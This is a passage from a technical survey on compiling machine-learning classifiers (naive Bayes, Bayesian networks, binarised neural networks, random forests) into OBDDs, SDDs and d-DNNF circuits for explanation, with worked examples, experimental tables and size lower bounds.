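The program tests the features in a fixed order and keeps a running total. A full decision tree would have 2ⁿ branches, so the program looks for partial instances that it can send to the same node. After it tests the first k features, what remains is a smaller classifier over the other features. Its weights are always the same, and only its starting total depends on the values seen so far. Two partial instances can share a node if their totals lead to the same decision for every combination of values of the remaining features.

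Take the version of the neuron with weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 and threshold 0.52. After the tests of A and B, the total is 0, 0.95, 1.15 or 2.10. Only C remains, and it either leaves the total alone or lowers it by 1.05. There are three cases:

- A total below 0.52 always ends in output 0.
- A total of at least 0.52 but less than 1.57 ends in output 1 if C = 0 and in output 0 if C = 1.
- A total of 1.57 or more always ends in output 1.

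The totals 0.95 and 1.15 both fall in the middle interval, so (A = 0, B = 1) and (A = 1, B = 0) lead to the same C node.

The program computes these *equivalence intervals* from the bottom of the diagram up. A total belongs to a node's interval if, for every value of the node's feature, adding that value's weight gives a total in the corresponding child's interval. The program stores each node with its interval. If a later partial instance at the same level has a total in a stored interval, the program reuses that node.

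The interval at the root gives the starting totals for which no decision changes. For the neuron, it runs from −0.43 up to, but not including, 0.42. Equivalently, the threshold could be any number above 0.10 and up to 0.95. In the pregnancy classifier, the prior probability could be anything from 0.684 to just under 0.970. A clinic where fewer than 87% of patients are pregnant may therefore be able to keep the same diagram and all the explanations computed from it.

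Chan and Darwiche also use the intervals to bound the size of the diagram. After k of n Boolean features have been set, there are at most 2ᵏ partial instances and at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1 different remaining classifiers. The second limit holds because, as the starting total rises, the classifier changes only when one of the 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ combinations of the remaining features crosses the threshold. The first limit is lower in the top half of the diagram and the second is lower in the bottom half. The diagram therefore has O(2^(n/2)) nodes, and building it takes O(n × 2^(n/2)) time. For 30 features, adding the lower limit at each level gives at most 98,317 nodes, compared with about a billion instances.

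Chan and Darwiche tested the algorithm on naive Bayes classifiers trained on public datasets, trying 102 feature orders for each. Some of the features have more than two values.

| Dataset | Features | Instances | Upper bound on nodes | Fewest nodes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 19,683 | 247 | 58 |
| House votes | 16 | 65,536 | 774 | 396 |
| Chess endgame | 36 | 10¹¹ | 917,488 | 59,905 |
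| Mushroom | 22 | 10¹⁴ | 10⁸ | 43,638 |

Building a diagram with about 60,000 nodes took less than five seconds. The mushroom diagram is far smaller than its bound partly because many of that classifier's probabilities are 0 or 1, which settle a decision at once. The order of the features mattered much less than for the classifier with pairs of features in an earlier section. The worst order gave at most about twice as many nodes as the best.

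These results show that the method is practical for a few dozen features. Chan and Darwiche put the limit at around 50, where 2^(n/2) is about 34 million. A 256-pixel image needs a different guarantee, because 2^(n/2) is then 2¹²⁸.

### Integer weights

If the weights and the threshold T are integers, many partial instances have exactly the same total. The program can then skip the intervals and create one node for each combination of a feature and a running total. For the neuron A + B − C ≥ 1, this gives six decision nodes:

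| Next feature | Total so far | If the feature is 0 | If the feature is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | B with total 0 | B with total 1 |
| B | 0 | C with total 0 | C with total 1 |
| B | 1 | C with total 1 | C with total 2 |
| C | 0 | Total 0, output 0 | Total −1, output 0 |
| C | 1 | Total 1, output 1 | Total 0, output 0 |
| C | 2 | Total 2, output 1 | Total 1, output 1 |

The C nodes with totals 0 and 2 are unnecessary because the output at each does not depend on C. Removing them leaves the four-node OBDD from the first section.

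Let W be the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold, which is 4 here. The running total lies between the sum of the negative weights and the sum of the positive weights, so each level has at most W + 1 nodes. The diagram therefore has O(nW) nodes, and since each node takes constant time to create, building it takes O(nW) time. Shi and colleagues describe this result as known and include the construction for completeness.

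The bound is consistent with the theorem that compiling naive Bayes classifiers is NP-hard, because W can be exponentially larger than the number of digits needed to write the weights. A compiler that was fast for all integer weights, however large, would also give a fast way to decide whether any subset of a list of integers adds up to exactly T, which is an NP-complete problem. One could compile two neurons with these integers as weights, one with threshold T and one with threshold T + 1, and count the positive instances of each. Counting on an OBDD is fast, and the counts differ exactly when some subset adds up to T.

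Trained classifiers rarely have integer weights, but a program can multiply the weights and threshold by a power of ten and drop the remaining decimals. Keeping one decimal turns the weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 and the threshold 0.52 into 11, 9, −10 and 5, which leaves the decisions unchanged and makes W 35. Keeping two decimals makes W 367. Dropping all the decimals gives 1, 0, −1 and 0. The resulting neuron outputs 1 when A ≥ C, which is wrong for two of the eight instances, 000 and 101.

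Shi and colleagues measured this trade-off on neurons with 256 inputs that distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, averaging over ten training runs. The neurons classified 98.6% of the test images correctly with two digits of precision and about 97.8% with one. The OBDDs grew exponentially with the number of digits, and all ten compilations ran out of memory at five digits. One or two digits were thus enough for this task and made it possible to compile classifiers with hundreds of features. However, the diagram represents the neuron with shortened weights, so an explanation computed from it is guaranteed to hold for the original neuron only if the two neurons make the same decisions. A bank can avoid this problem by using the shortened weights for its actual decisions.

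### When features depend on each other

In a general Bayesian network, the features may be related even within a class. For example, a disease may cause an unobserved infection that raises both temperature and pulse. How strongly a fast pulse indicates the disease then depends on the temperature, so a fixed weight for each feature value no longer works.

*Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2019) handles such networks by looking for a hidden variable H that separates the features into two groups, U and V. Once H is known, the features in V must carry no further information about the class or U. The joint probabilities of the class and H then contain everything that the observed values u of U reveal about the rest of the problem.

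Let t be the probability threshold, and suppose H is 0 or 1. Shih (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers*, defines two numbers

aₕ = Pr(class 1 and H = h, given u) − t × Pr(H = h, given u)

for h = 0 and h = 1. For values v of the remaining features, the output is 1 when

a₀ × Pr(v given H = 0) + a₁ × Pr(v given H = 1) ≥ 0

Suppose t = 1/2 and the joint probabilities after observing u are as follows:

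| | H = 1 | H = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Class 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Then a₁ = 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 and a₀ = 0.15 − 0.30 = −0.15. The output is 1 when v is at most 2/3 as likely under H = 0 as under H = 1. This limit of 2/3 has the same role as the running total, so the program can use equivalence intervals again. If another partial instance gives the same signs and a limit of 0.70, it leaves the same remaining classifier unless some v has a likelihood ratio between 2/3 and 0.70.

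The algorithm repeats this split until it has a sequence of blocks of features, with a separating variable between consecutive blocks. It builds a full decision tree within each block and merges nodes only where a block ends, so the size of the largest block strongly affects the running time. With 30 Boolean features in five blocks of six, the number of probability calculations is proportional to 5 × 2⁶ = 320. If no variable separates the features, they form a single block, and the number is proportional to 2³⁰, about a billion.

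Shih's experiments show the same effect. For the emdec6g network, a classifier with 27 features had a largest block of 10 and took 11 seconds to compile. With 30 features, the largest block grew to 21 and compilation took 2,487 seconds, though the resulting OBDD had only 4,154 nodes. In the largest case, the tcc4e network with 38 features, compilation took about 25 hours and produced an OBDD with 22,508 nodes. The larger classifiers were difficult to compile, but the resulting OBDDs were small enough to use easily.

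### Deciding early in a feature tree

*Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, March 2026) presents a faster algorithm that arranges the features in a tree instead of a sequence of blocks and stops once it detects that the remaining features make no difference.

The tree comes from a *jointree*, a standard structure for calculating probabilities in Bayesian networks. The jointree's nodes are groups of variables called *clusters*. Each variable appears in some cluster together with its parents in the network, and if a variable appears in two clusters, it also appears in every cluster between them. The variables that two neighbouring clusters share are their *separator*. Once their values are known, the variables only on one side of the separator are independent of those only on the other. A *feature tree* is a connected part of the jointree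 that contains the class variable and all the features. A separator can contain several variables, whereas the 2019 algorithm needs a single binary variable at each split.

The program assigns values to features as it moves through the feature tree. At a separator that contains neither features nor the class variable, it checks whether the values u that it has assigned so far already settle the decision. To compare class i with class j, it calculates

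Δₛ = Pr(class i, u and s) − Pr(class j, u and s)

for every combination s of values of the separator. The remaining features v favour class i over class j when the sum of Δₛ × Pr(v given s) over all s is positive. Since probabilities cannot be negative, the signs of the Δₛ can be enough:

- If every Δₛ is zero or negative for some other class j, no instance that extends u belongs to class i.
- If every Δₛ is positive for every other class j, all instances that extend u belong to class i.
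- Otherwise, the program assigns values to more features.

In the table above, the difference between class 1 and class 0 is 0.20 for H = 1 and −0.30 for H = 0, so the program continues. If the column for H = 0 were 0.35 and 0.25, both differences would be positive, and the output would be 1 whatever the remaining features were. The test can miss decisions that are already settled. With differences of 0.200 and −0.001, the output can be 0 only if some v is at least 200 times as likely under H = 0 as under H = 1. The program continues even if no such v exists, because it checks only the signs.

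For each class, the program builds a decomposable circuit for the instances outside the class. Negating it gives an OR-decomposable circuit for the class, from which a program can compute complete and general reasons in linear time. The first circuit is also a d-DNNF circuit, because the inputs of each or-gate require different values for the same group of features.

With a circuit for each class, the program can answer more specific questions. In Zhang and Darwiche's example, a disease has types 0, 1 and 2, and the classifier diagnoses type 2 in a patient with high blood pressure, a positive CT scan and a normal heart rate. Changing only the blood pressure to normal changes the diagnosis to type 1. To find out what would lead to type 0, the program compiles a circuit for "not type 0" and computes the contrastive reasons from it. Each of these reasons involves two features, such as a low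 heart rate together with a negative CT scan.

### The 2026 experiment

Zhang and Darwiche compared their program with the 2019 one on 554 problems from five networks. Each problem combines a network, a set of features, a class variable and a threshold. All class variables are binary because the older program cannot handle more than two classes. Half the problems use a threshold of 0.5. The others use the average probability of the class over all instances, which usually makes the two outputs more balanced and the problem harder.

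| Network | Variables | Features used | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| win95pts | 76 | 16 | 66 |
| cpcs54 | 54 | 13 | 24 |
| andes | 223 | 19 or 22 | 344 |
| tcc4e | 98 | 27 or 30 | 62 |
| emdec6g | 168 | 29 | 58 |

With a limit of four hours per problem and the same type of processor, the new program solved 492 problems and the old one solved 166. The new program is written in Python and the old one in Java, which is usually faster, so the programming language is unlikely to explain the improvement. But andes, a network for assessing students, accounts for 62% of the problems, so the totals depend heavily on how well each program handles that network.

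Zhang and Darwiche also give figures for four hard andes problems from the 2019 work, each with 22 features and therefore 4,194,304 instances:

| Class variable | Old size (nodes) | New size (nodes) | Old time (seconds) | New time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKE | 2,107 | 1,725 | 27,495 | 262 |
| MDA | 5,454 | 2,894 | 26,614 | 1,936 |
| CNBG | 2,893 | 2,453 | 24,374 | 30 |
| TK | 47 | 5 | 11,708 | 12 |

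The new program was 14 to 976 times as fast on these four, but those ratios are less reliable than the comparison on the 554 problems. The old times probably come from the original experiments on a different computer, because they match the times in Shih's thesis to the second and three of them exceed the four-hour limit. The sizes are also only roughly comparable, since one OBDD node corresponds to several gates in a circuit. Still, both programs produced circuits far smaller than a table of all instances. For CNBG, 2,453 nodes describe a class with 1,719,892 instances.

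In the worst case, the early test never succeeds, so the program has to examine all 2ⁿ instances and the circuit can have up to about n × 2ⁿ nodes. The time is at most exponential in what Zhang and Darwiche call the *compilation width*, which depends on the network and the feature tree. With all 22 features of andes, this width averages 27.7, compared with 40 for running a separate probability calculation on every instance. If the variables are binary, the worst-case bound is about 5,000 times lower. The new program failed to finish 62 of the 554 problems.

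### Approximate diagrams

Some weighted sums have no small OBDD in any feature order, so no exact compiler can guarantee a small diagram, even for naive Bayes classifiers. If a few wrong decisions are allowed, a small diagram can be guaranteed for many Bayesian networks. Chubarian and Turán proved this for networks in which each feature depends on the class and at most one other feature in *Interpretability of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2020). They extended the result to networks of bounded treewidth in *Approximating bounded tree-width Bayesian network classifiers with OBDD* (2020).

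Chubarian, Joyce and Turán (2025), in *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width*, outline the method. In these networks the class directly influences every feature, and there are no hidden variables. The log-odds is then a sum in which some weights belong to combinations of features. A classifier might output 1 when

A + B − C + AC ≥ 1

After the tests of A and B, the partial instances 10 and 01 both have a total of 1. If C = 1, the first ends with a total of 1 and the second with 0, so they need different nodes. Each node must therefore store the running total and the values of any tested features that still appear in unfinished terms. If the network has small treewidth, a suitable feature order keeps the number of stored values small.

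There may still be exponentially many totals. Chan and Darwiche's program merges two totals only if every combination of the remaining features gives both the same output. The approximate method also merges them if the combinations that give different outputs are improbable. For each node, it considers the probability that random values of the remaining features lead to output 1. When the stored values are the same, a higher total never lowers this probability, so the method can use binary search to choose a limited number of totals at each level and merge the others into those, without building the full diagram.

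For a network of treewidth k with n Boolean features and q-bit probabilities, the method builds an OBDD with error at most ε. The OBDD's size and construction time are both polynomial in nᵏ, q and 1/ε, so for a constant k, the method avoids the exponential worst case of the exact algorithms. The theorem does not show how large the diagrams are in practice. Chubarian and colleagues' experiments instead test whether a learning algorithm recovers the interactions between features.

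The error also affects explanations. It is measured under the network's own distribution over instances, so mistakes on improbable instances count for little, but a sufficient reason has to hold for every instance, even improbable ones. If the approximate diagram is wrong about even one instance, a reason computed from it may fail for the real classifier, and a counterfactual may not reverse the decision. Running the original classifier once can confirm a counterfactual, but not a sufficient reason. Expected outputs, and therefore SHAP scores, can also be less accurate than ε suggests. For example, if the diagram is wrong for 1% of all applicants, and they all belong to a group that makes up a tenth of the population, it is wrong for 10% of that group.

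## How are neural networks and tree ensembles compiled?

The methods for linear and Bayesian network classifiers analyse a single sum or a single probability distribution. A neural network contains many sums that feed into one another, and a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. Compilers handle such classifiers in two main ways. A *bottom-up* compiler builds a diagram for each part and then joins the diagrams. A *top-down* compiler writes the whole classifier as one formula, searches for its satisfying assignments, and records the search as a circuit.

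### Joining diagrams from the bottom up

An example network has two hidden neurons and outputs 1 only when both of them output 1. The first is the neuron from the earlier sections, which outputs 1 when A + B − C ≥ 1. The second outputs 1 when B + C ≥ 1. With the variables in the order A, B, C, the first neuron's OBDD has four decision nodes and the second's has two.

To join the OBDDs with "and", the compiler follows both at once. After the tests of A and B, there are four cases:

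- With A = 0 and B = 0, the first diagram has ended in 0, so the joint output is 0.
- With A = 0 and B = 1, the second diagram has ended in 1, so the joint output depends only on the first, which needs C = 0.
- With A = 1 and B = 0, the first diagram needs C = 0 and the second needs C = 1. The joint output is 0 either way, so the compiler drops the test of C.
- With A = 1 and B = 1, both diagrams have ended in 1, so the joint output is 1.

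The new OBDD has four decision nodes. Each such step takes polynomial time, but the sizes can multiply, so joining ten diagrams of 100 nodes each could produce up to about 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ nodes. Merging equal nodes usually keeps the number far lower. Still, the compiler may run out of memory on an intermediate diagram even if the final one would have been small.

### Searching a formula from the top down

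Top-down compilers usually start from a CNF. Masina, Civini and colleagues (2026), in *d-DNNF Modulo Theories*, give a simplified version of the procedure, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 unless two neighbouring features in the list A, B, C, D, E are both 0:

(A ∨ B) ∧ (B ∨ C) ∧ (C ∨ D) ∧ (D ∨ E)

The program picks a variable, here C, and tries both values. If C = 0, the two middle clauses force B = 1 and D = 1, which also satisfies the other two clauses. If C = 1, the clauses A ∨ B and D ∨ E remain. They share no variables, so the program compiles them separately and joins the results with an and-gate. This gives

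[¬C ∧ B ∧ D] ∨ [C ∧ (A ∨ (¬A ∧ B)) ∧ (D ∨ (¬D ∧ E))]

The left side has 4 satisfying assignments and the right side has 3 × 3 = 9, so the classifier has 13 positive instances.

The program also stores, or *caches*, the circuit for each formula it has compiled. If it had started with B instead of C, the clause D ∨ E would have remained after B = 0 and again after B = 1 and C = 1. The second time, the program would have reused the circuit from the first.

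Each choice of a variable produces a decision gate, and each split produces a decomposable and-gate, so the result is a decision-DNNF circuit. The search can take exponential time if the formula rarely splits and the same remaining subformulas rarely recur.

Few classifiers come as a CNF. The standard way to convert a circuit to CNF, the *Tseitin transformation*, gives each gate its own auxiliary variable. For example, a variable z for the gate A ∧ B needs three clauses: ¬z ∨ A, ¬z ∨ B and z ∨ ¬A ∨ ¬B. If each gate has two inputs, the CNF is only a constant factor larger than the circuit. But the auxiliary variables remain in the compiled form, where they complicate the search for sufficient reasons, as explained earlier.

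### A network that distinguishes digits

Shi and colleagues used the bottom-up method in 2020 to compile networks with binary inputs and step activations. A neuron with a step activation outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, so every signal in these networks is 0 or 1. The compiler turns each neuron into a circuit using the algorithm for linear classifiers. It connects these circuits the way the neurons are connected in the network, then works through the combined circuit gate by gate to produce one SDD.

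Shi and colleagues' test images were handwritten digits of 16 × 16 black or white pixels. Each network distinguished two digits and was *convolutional*, meaning it applied the same small neuron, or filter, at many positions. The first layer applied a 3 × 3 filter at 49 positions, the second applied a 2 × 2 filter to the results at nine positions, and a single output neuron combined those nine values. They trained each network with smooth activations, then replaced these with step functions.

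| Digits | Test accuracy | SDD nodes | Average robustness | Maximum robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 98.74% | 5,900 | Not given | Not given |
| 1 and 2, first network | 98.18% | 1,298 | 11.77 | 27 |
| 1 and 2, second network | 96.93% | 203 | 3.62 | 13 |

Robustness is again the distance to the nearest counterfactual, here measured in pixels, and the averages cover all 2²⁵⁶ possible images. To compute them, the program builds an SDD for the positive instances that stay positive after any single flip. It repeats this step on the result to find the instances that stay positive after any two flips, and so on, counting the instances each time. The neuron A + B − C ≥ 1, for example, has four positive instances. Only one of them, A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, stays positive after any single flip, and none stays positive after every possible pair of flips. The negative instances need a separate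 run.

The two networks for the digits 1 and 2 had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. Their accuracy differs by little more than one percentage point, but one is three times as robust as the other on average across all 2²⁵⁶ images. Nearly all of those images look like random noise, however, and the average robustness on the test images is closer, at 4.47 and 2.61.

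The SDD for the digits 0 and 1 also yielded a sufficient reason of only three white pixels for one image of a 0. Those three pixels guarantee the decision, whatever the other 253 are. Shi and colleagues filled in the others to draw a recognisable 1, and the network still classified the image as a 0.

The study gives no compile times for these networks, so it does not show how much work the SDDs saved. The networks are also simpler than their 256 inputs suggest, because the filters do not reach the right and bottom edges of the image and at most 169 pixels can affect the output. Each of the output neuron's nine inputs depends on a 5 × 5 patch of pixels, and neighbouring patches overlap only along their borders. This probably helped keep the SDDs small, because the compiler was joining circuits that shared few variables.

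### Compiling larger networks

In 2019, Shih, Darwiche and Choi proposed a compiler that learns an OBDD by testing the network. A SAT solver looks for an instance on which the current OBDD and the network disagree. The compiler uses any such instance to correct the OBDD, then repeats the search. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports that this takes n comparisons and more than 6n² tests of single instances for a final OBDD with n nodes. An OBDD with 10,000 nodes would need 10,000 comparisons and over 600 million tests. *BDD4BNN* describes the networks the compiler could handle as toys, such as one with 64 inputs and five hidden neurons.

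Zhang and colleagues' own compiler works on binarised networks. Since the weights are all −1 or 1, each neuron only counts how many of its inputs are 1 where the weight is 1, or 0 where the weight is −1, and outputs 1 if the count reaches a threshold. For example, the neuron A + B − C ≥ 1 outputs 1 when at least two of A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0 hold. An OBDD for "at least k of n" needs only k × (n − k + 1) decision nodes, which is 2 × 2 = 4 here.

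The compiler joins the diagrams for the neurons in a layer, then joins the layers and removes the variables between them. To save work, it considers only those combinations of signals that the previous layer can actually produce. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to recognise all ten digits and tried to compile them for every possible input, with a limit of eight hours:

| Inputs | Hidden neurons per layer | Test accuracy | Nodes | Time |
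|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 12% | 288 | Almost none |
| 16 | 32 | 29% | 18,864 | 0.8 seconds |
| 16 | 64, 32 | 25% | 17,636 | 28 seconds |
| 36 | 15, 10 | 27% | 152,830,875 | 3 hours |
| 64 | 10 | 49% | None | Over 8 hours |

Guessing would give an accuracy of about 10%, so the networks that the compiler could handle in full were barely useful as classifiers.

It could handle much larger networks near a single image. One network had 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 30 to 50 neurons, and an accuracy of 88%. Compiling its behaviour on all images within six pixel changes of a given image took four minutes on average and produced a diagram with 2.9 million nodes. The diagram covers about 3 × 10¹⁴ of the roughly 10²³⁶ possible images. A sufficient reason computed from it holds only within six changes of the original image. That image is in effect fixed at compilation, so a user with a different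 image generally has to compile a new diagram.

Shi and colleagues could compile a network with 256 inputs, while Zhang and colleagues ran out of time at 64. Much of the difference probably comes from how the neurons are connected. In Zhang and colleagues' networks, every neuron in the first layer takes every pixel as input, so all the diagrams share all their variables. Their networks also had ten classes instead of two. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of neurons per layer affected compile time more than the number of layers, consistent with the earlier result that SHAP scores for binarised networks are tractable when the width is small. For now, these studies support compiling a network over all its inputs only if it is tiny or sparsely connected.

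### Random forests

The neuron A + B − C ≥ 1 is also a random forest. It has three trees, each with one test: the first votes for output 1 if A = 1, the second if B = 1, and the third if C = 0. The usual encoding of a forest has one auxiliary variable per tree, and here it is

z₁ ⇔ A, z₂ ⇔ B, z₃ ⇔ ¬C, y ⇔ (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ ≥ 2)

In a larger tree, the right-hand side lists the paths that lead to a vote for output 1. This is the two-class version of Audemard and colleagues' encoding, and *ASTERYX* (2022) describes how to convert it to CNF. The auxiliary variables keep the CNF short. Without them, a majority vote of 101 trees would need about 2 × 10²⁹ clauses, one for every set of 51 trees.

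Neither part of the encoding is large on its own. The formulas for the trees grow with the number and length of their paths, and an OBDD for the vote of 101 trees has 51 × 51 = 2,601 decision nodes. If no two trees tested the same feature, a compiler could replace each of these nodes with the diagram of the corresponding tree and finish quickly. The compiled form grows because several trees share features. Fixing an applicant's income, for example, may change what many trees still have to test, and the compiler has to track all these effects together.

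Compilers face the same difficulty with boosted trees, which also share features.

Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, avoid auxiliary variables by using a *sorting network*. This is a fixed arrangement of comparators, each of which takes two inputs and outputs the larger and the smaller. For values of 0 and 1, the larger is the "or" of the inputs and the smaller is the "and". Sorting the trees' votes puts the 1s first, so the second output is 1 exactly when at least two trees vote 1. For the forest above, this output simplifies to

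[(A ∨ B) ∧ ¬C] ∨ (A ∧ B)

The circuit uses only features and is correct for all eight instances. But it is not deterministic, because the instance 110 makes both sides true, and it is not OR-decomposable, because both sides contain A and B. A program still has to compile it further before explanation queries become fast.

With more than two classes, the program compares them in pairs. Class 1 has at least as many votes as class 2 if the number of trees that vote for class 1 plus the number that don't vote for class 2 is at least the total number of trees. The circuit for class 1 requires this condition to hold against every other class. If two classes tie for the most votes, the instance belongs to both.

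Ji and Darwiche compared the time to build these circuits with the time an existing method takes to compile the forest into a decision diagram. The trees in the following forests all have a depth of 4:

| Dataset | Features | Trees | Circuit nodes | Circuit time (seconds) | Diagram nodes | Diagram time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mofn-3-7-10 | 10 | 100 | 4,100 | 0.21 | 15 | 0.16 |
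| iris | 4 | 100 | 25,125 | 2.05 | 1,802 | 2.58 |
| phoneme | 5 | 100 | 6,199 | 0.30 | 1,410,646 | 1,788 |
| ecoli | 7 | 100 | 83,106 | 7.11 | 1,109,022 | 3,297 |
| ionosphere | 34 | 15 | 504 | 0.01 | 264,003 | 689 |

The number of trees does not reliably predict the size of the diagram. The forest with 15 trees has a diagram with 264,003 nodes, while the diagram for one with 100 trees has only 15 because that forest's decisions follow a simple pattern. Circuits are usually much faster to build than diagrams, but the hardest work remains after they are built. Diagrams also leave some work for later, since Ji and Darwiche note that the circuits extracted from them do not allow complete reasons to be computed in linear time.

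Ji and Darwiche obtain circuits that do by running the same sorting network on decision graphs instead of formulas. Each comparator then has to join two graphs, which can be slow. While joining them, the program records which values of each feature are still possible on the current path. If the applicant is already known to be over 40 on that path, for example, the program leaves out the test for being over 30. Ji and Darwiche have no useful bound on how long this step takes.

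### Numeric features

Trees often test a numeric feature against several thresholds. If a compiler treats "age above 30" and "age above 40" as independent Boolean variables, the circuit will include impossible inputs, such as a person who is above 40 but not above 30.

Suppose a forest approves applicants who have a job and are either above 30 or not above 40. Everyone meets the age condition, so having a job is a sufficient reason for approval. A plain compiler also includes impossible applicants who are above 40 but not above 30, and the formula rejects them. A program using the compiled circuit would therefore add an unnecessary age condition to the reason. It would also count 3 positive combinations out of 8 instead of the correct 3 out of 6.

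One remedy is to divide each feature into the intervals between its thresholds and treat the intervals as values. The applicant's age then has three values: up to 30, above 30 and up to 40, and above 40. Replacing an age with its interval loses nothing, because the forest's output is the same for every age in that interval if the other features stay fixed. In *On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests*, Choi, Shih and colleagues (2020) compare ways to represent such values with Boolean variables. They recommend one variable per interval, with a rule that exactly one is true.

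How the rule is added to the formula depends on the query. To count instances, a program can join the rule to the classifier with "and", so that impossible combinations get the output 0. But joining them this way gives wrong answers for sufficient reasons. Suppose a bank approves everyone who is above 40 or has a high income. Being above 40 is then sufficient for approval. However, the income variables can be assigned so that income is both low and high, and the joined formula outputs 0 for that combination, so being above 40 no longer appears sufficient. Choi and colleagues therefore compute reasons from the formula "if the rule holds, the classifier outputs 1", which is true for every impossible combination.

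They also represent a value by ruling out the others, so "above 40" becomes "not up to 30 and not between 30 and 40". A reason can then include the condition "not between 30 and 40", which covers two separate age ranges. The original threshold tests cannot express this condition without an "or".

Darwiche mentions forests with so many thresholds that a single feature has thousands of intervals. With a variable for each of 1,000 intervals, the encoding must rule out 499,500 pairs, since no two intervals can be true together. Keeping the 999 threshold tests as variables takes only 998 rules, each stating that a value above one threshold is also above the next lower one.

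### d-DNNF modulo theories

Masina and colleagues presented a general method for such linked tests in March 2026. It handles formulas whose variables stand for statements in a background theory, such as arithmetic. The tests may also combine features, as in "debt minus savings is at most 3". Before compilation, a program lists *theory lemmas*, clauses that the theory makes true, such as "the value is not above 40, or it is above 30". An ordinary compiler then processes the formula together with the lemmas.

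Solvers for such formulas usually add lemmas only when they run into a contradiction. Masina and colleagues explain that this fails for a top-down compiler because of the step that splits the formula into independent parts. Their example is

[(x₁ ≤ 0) ∨ (x₂ ≤ 0)] ∧ [(x₁ ≥ 1) ∨ (x₂ ≥ 1)]

The two clauses contain four different tests, so the compiler would split them without detecting that x₁ ≤ 0 contradicts x₁ ≥ 1. The resulting circuit would have 3 × 3 = 9 satisfying assignments. Adding the lemmas "not both x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≥ 1" and "not both x₂ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 1" before compilation connects the clauses and leaves only the two possible assignments.

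The method produces two kinds of circuit, for the same reason that Choi and colleagues use their rule in two ways. One circuit outputs 0 for impossible assignments, so a program can use it to check consistency and count. The other outputs 1 for them, so a program can use it to test implicants. A bank that wants both counts and sufficient reasons may therefore have to compile its classifier twice. The program counts combinations of test results, so a narrow age band has the same weight as a wide one unless the user adds probabilities.

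Masina and colleagues tested circuits of the first kind on 450 artificial problems with linear arithmetic. They allowed an hour to find the lemmas with 45 parallel processes and another hour to compile. For d-DNNF, finding the lemmas took most of the time. For OBDDs and SDDs, compilation took longer, and far fewer problems finished. Among those that did, the compiled circuits were usually smaller than the original formulas, though these were mostly the smaller problems.

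The circuits were most useful for counting. The d-DNNF circuits answered each of 1,000 counting queries, taken from the 100 problems with the slowest lemma searches, in a fraction of a second. A solver that listed the assignments one by one failed to answer 556 of them within ten minutes each. Masina and colleagues acknowledge that this was a weak baseline, but they knew of no better one. The advantage was much smaller for checking whether a formula implies a clause, which both methods did in a fraction of a second.

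None of these problems was a trained classifier. Each test in an ordinary forest compares one feature with one threshold, so a program can write down all the necessary lemmas without the slow search. The search matters for classifiers whose tests combine several features.

Every test that a query mentions must also be known at compile time. Suppose a forest has thresholds at 30 and 40, and an applicant asks whether being above 35 would have been enough. The bank can answer from the circuit only if it included a test for being above 35 before compiling.

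## How large must a compiled classifier be?

Compilation takes time to run and space to store the result, and a slow compilation can still produce a small result. Shih's slowest Bayesian network classifier took about a day to compile into a fairly small OBDD, so a faster algorithm could have saved most of that time. But if the smallest OBDD for a classifier has 10²⁰ nodes, no algorithm can help, because it would still have to output every node.

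Some functions provably have no small circuit in a given language. The proofs do not assume that P ≠ NP or that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, but they cover only particular languages, whereas the non-compilability results discussed earlier cover every possible format.

### Covering the positive instances with rectangles

The main method divides the features into two groups. A *rectangle* is a set of instances formed by combining every member of some set of partial instances over the first group with every member of some set over the second. For the neuron that outputs 1 when A + B − C ≥ 1, let the groups be {A, B} and {C}. Two rectangles cover its four positive instances:

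- The partial instances 01 and 10 combine with C = 0 to give 010 and 100.
- The partial instance 11 combines with C = 0 and C = 1 to give 110 and 111.

In an OBDD, the positive instances whose paths pass through a given node form a rectangle, because the rest of the path does not depend on how it reached the node. *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters* (2018) uses this to relate the width of an OBDD to the number of rectangles. If a function needs many rectangles for some split of its variables into two groups, every OBDD that tests the first group before the second must be large.

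Suppose a bank has n requirements, and an applicant can meet requirement i in two ways, xᵢ or yᵢ:

(x₁ ∨ y₁) ∧ (x₂ ∨ y₂) ∧ … ∧ (xₙ ∨ yₙ)

If all the x-features are in one group and all the y-features are in the other, the function needs 2ⁿ rectangles for n requirements, which is over a million for twenty. *Connecting Width and Structure in Knowledge Compilation (Extended Version)* (2017) takes this bound from communication complexity. With two requirements, four kinds of applicant meet each requirement in exactly one way: x = 00 with y = 11, 01 with 10, 10 with 01, and 11 with 00. No two of them can share a rectangle of positive instances, so the function needs four rectangles. For example, a rectangle containing the first two would also contain x = 00 with y = 10, which fails the second requirement. If each xᵢ is instead in the same group as its yᵢ, one rectangle is enough.

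A DNNF circuit can use a good split of the features, and even different splits at different gates. The method still works, because *Knowledge Compilation Meets Communication Complexity* (Bova, Capelli and colleagues, 2016) proves that any function with a DNNF circuit of s gates has a cover of at most s *balanced* rectangles, which may use different splits. A rectangle is balanced if each group in its split contains at least a third of the features. Without this condition the theorem would give no useful lower bound on circuit size, because any function could be covered by splitting off a single feature x and using one rectangle for x = 0 and another for x = 1.

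The proof takes the circuit apart:

1. Start at the top gate and move down, always to the input with more variables, until between a third and two thirds of the features lie below the current gate.
2. Collect the positive instances that the circuit accepts by way of this gate. Given two of them, take the values of the features below the gate from one and the remaining values from the other. The circuit accepts this mixture too, because decomposability keeps the two groups of features apart. The collected instances therefore form a rectangle.
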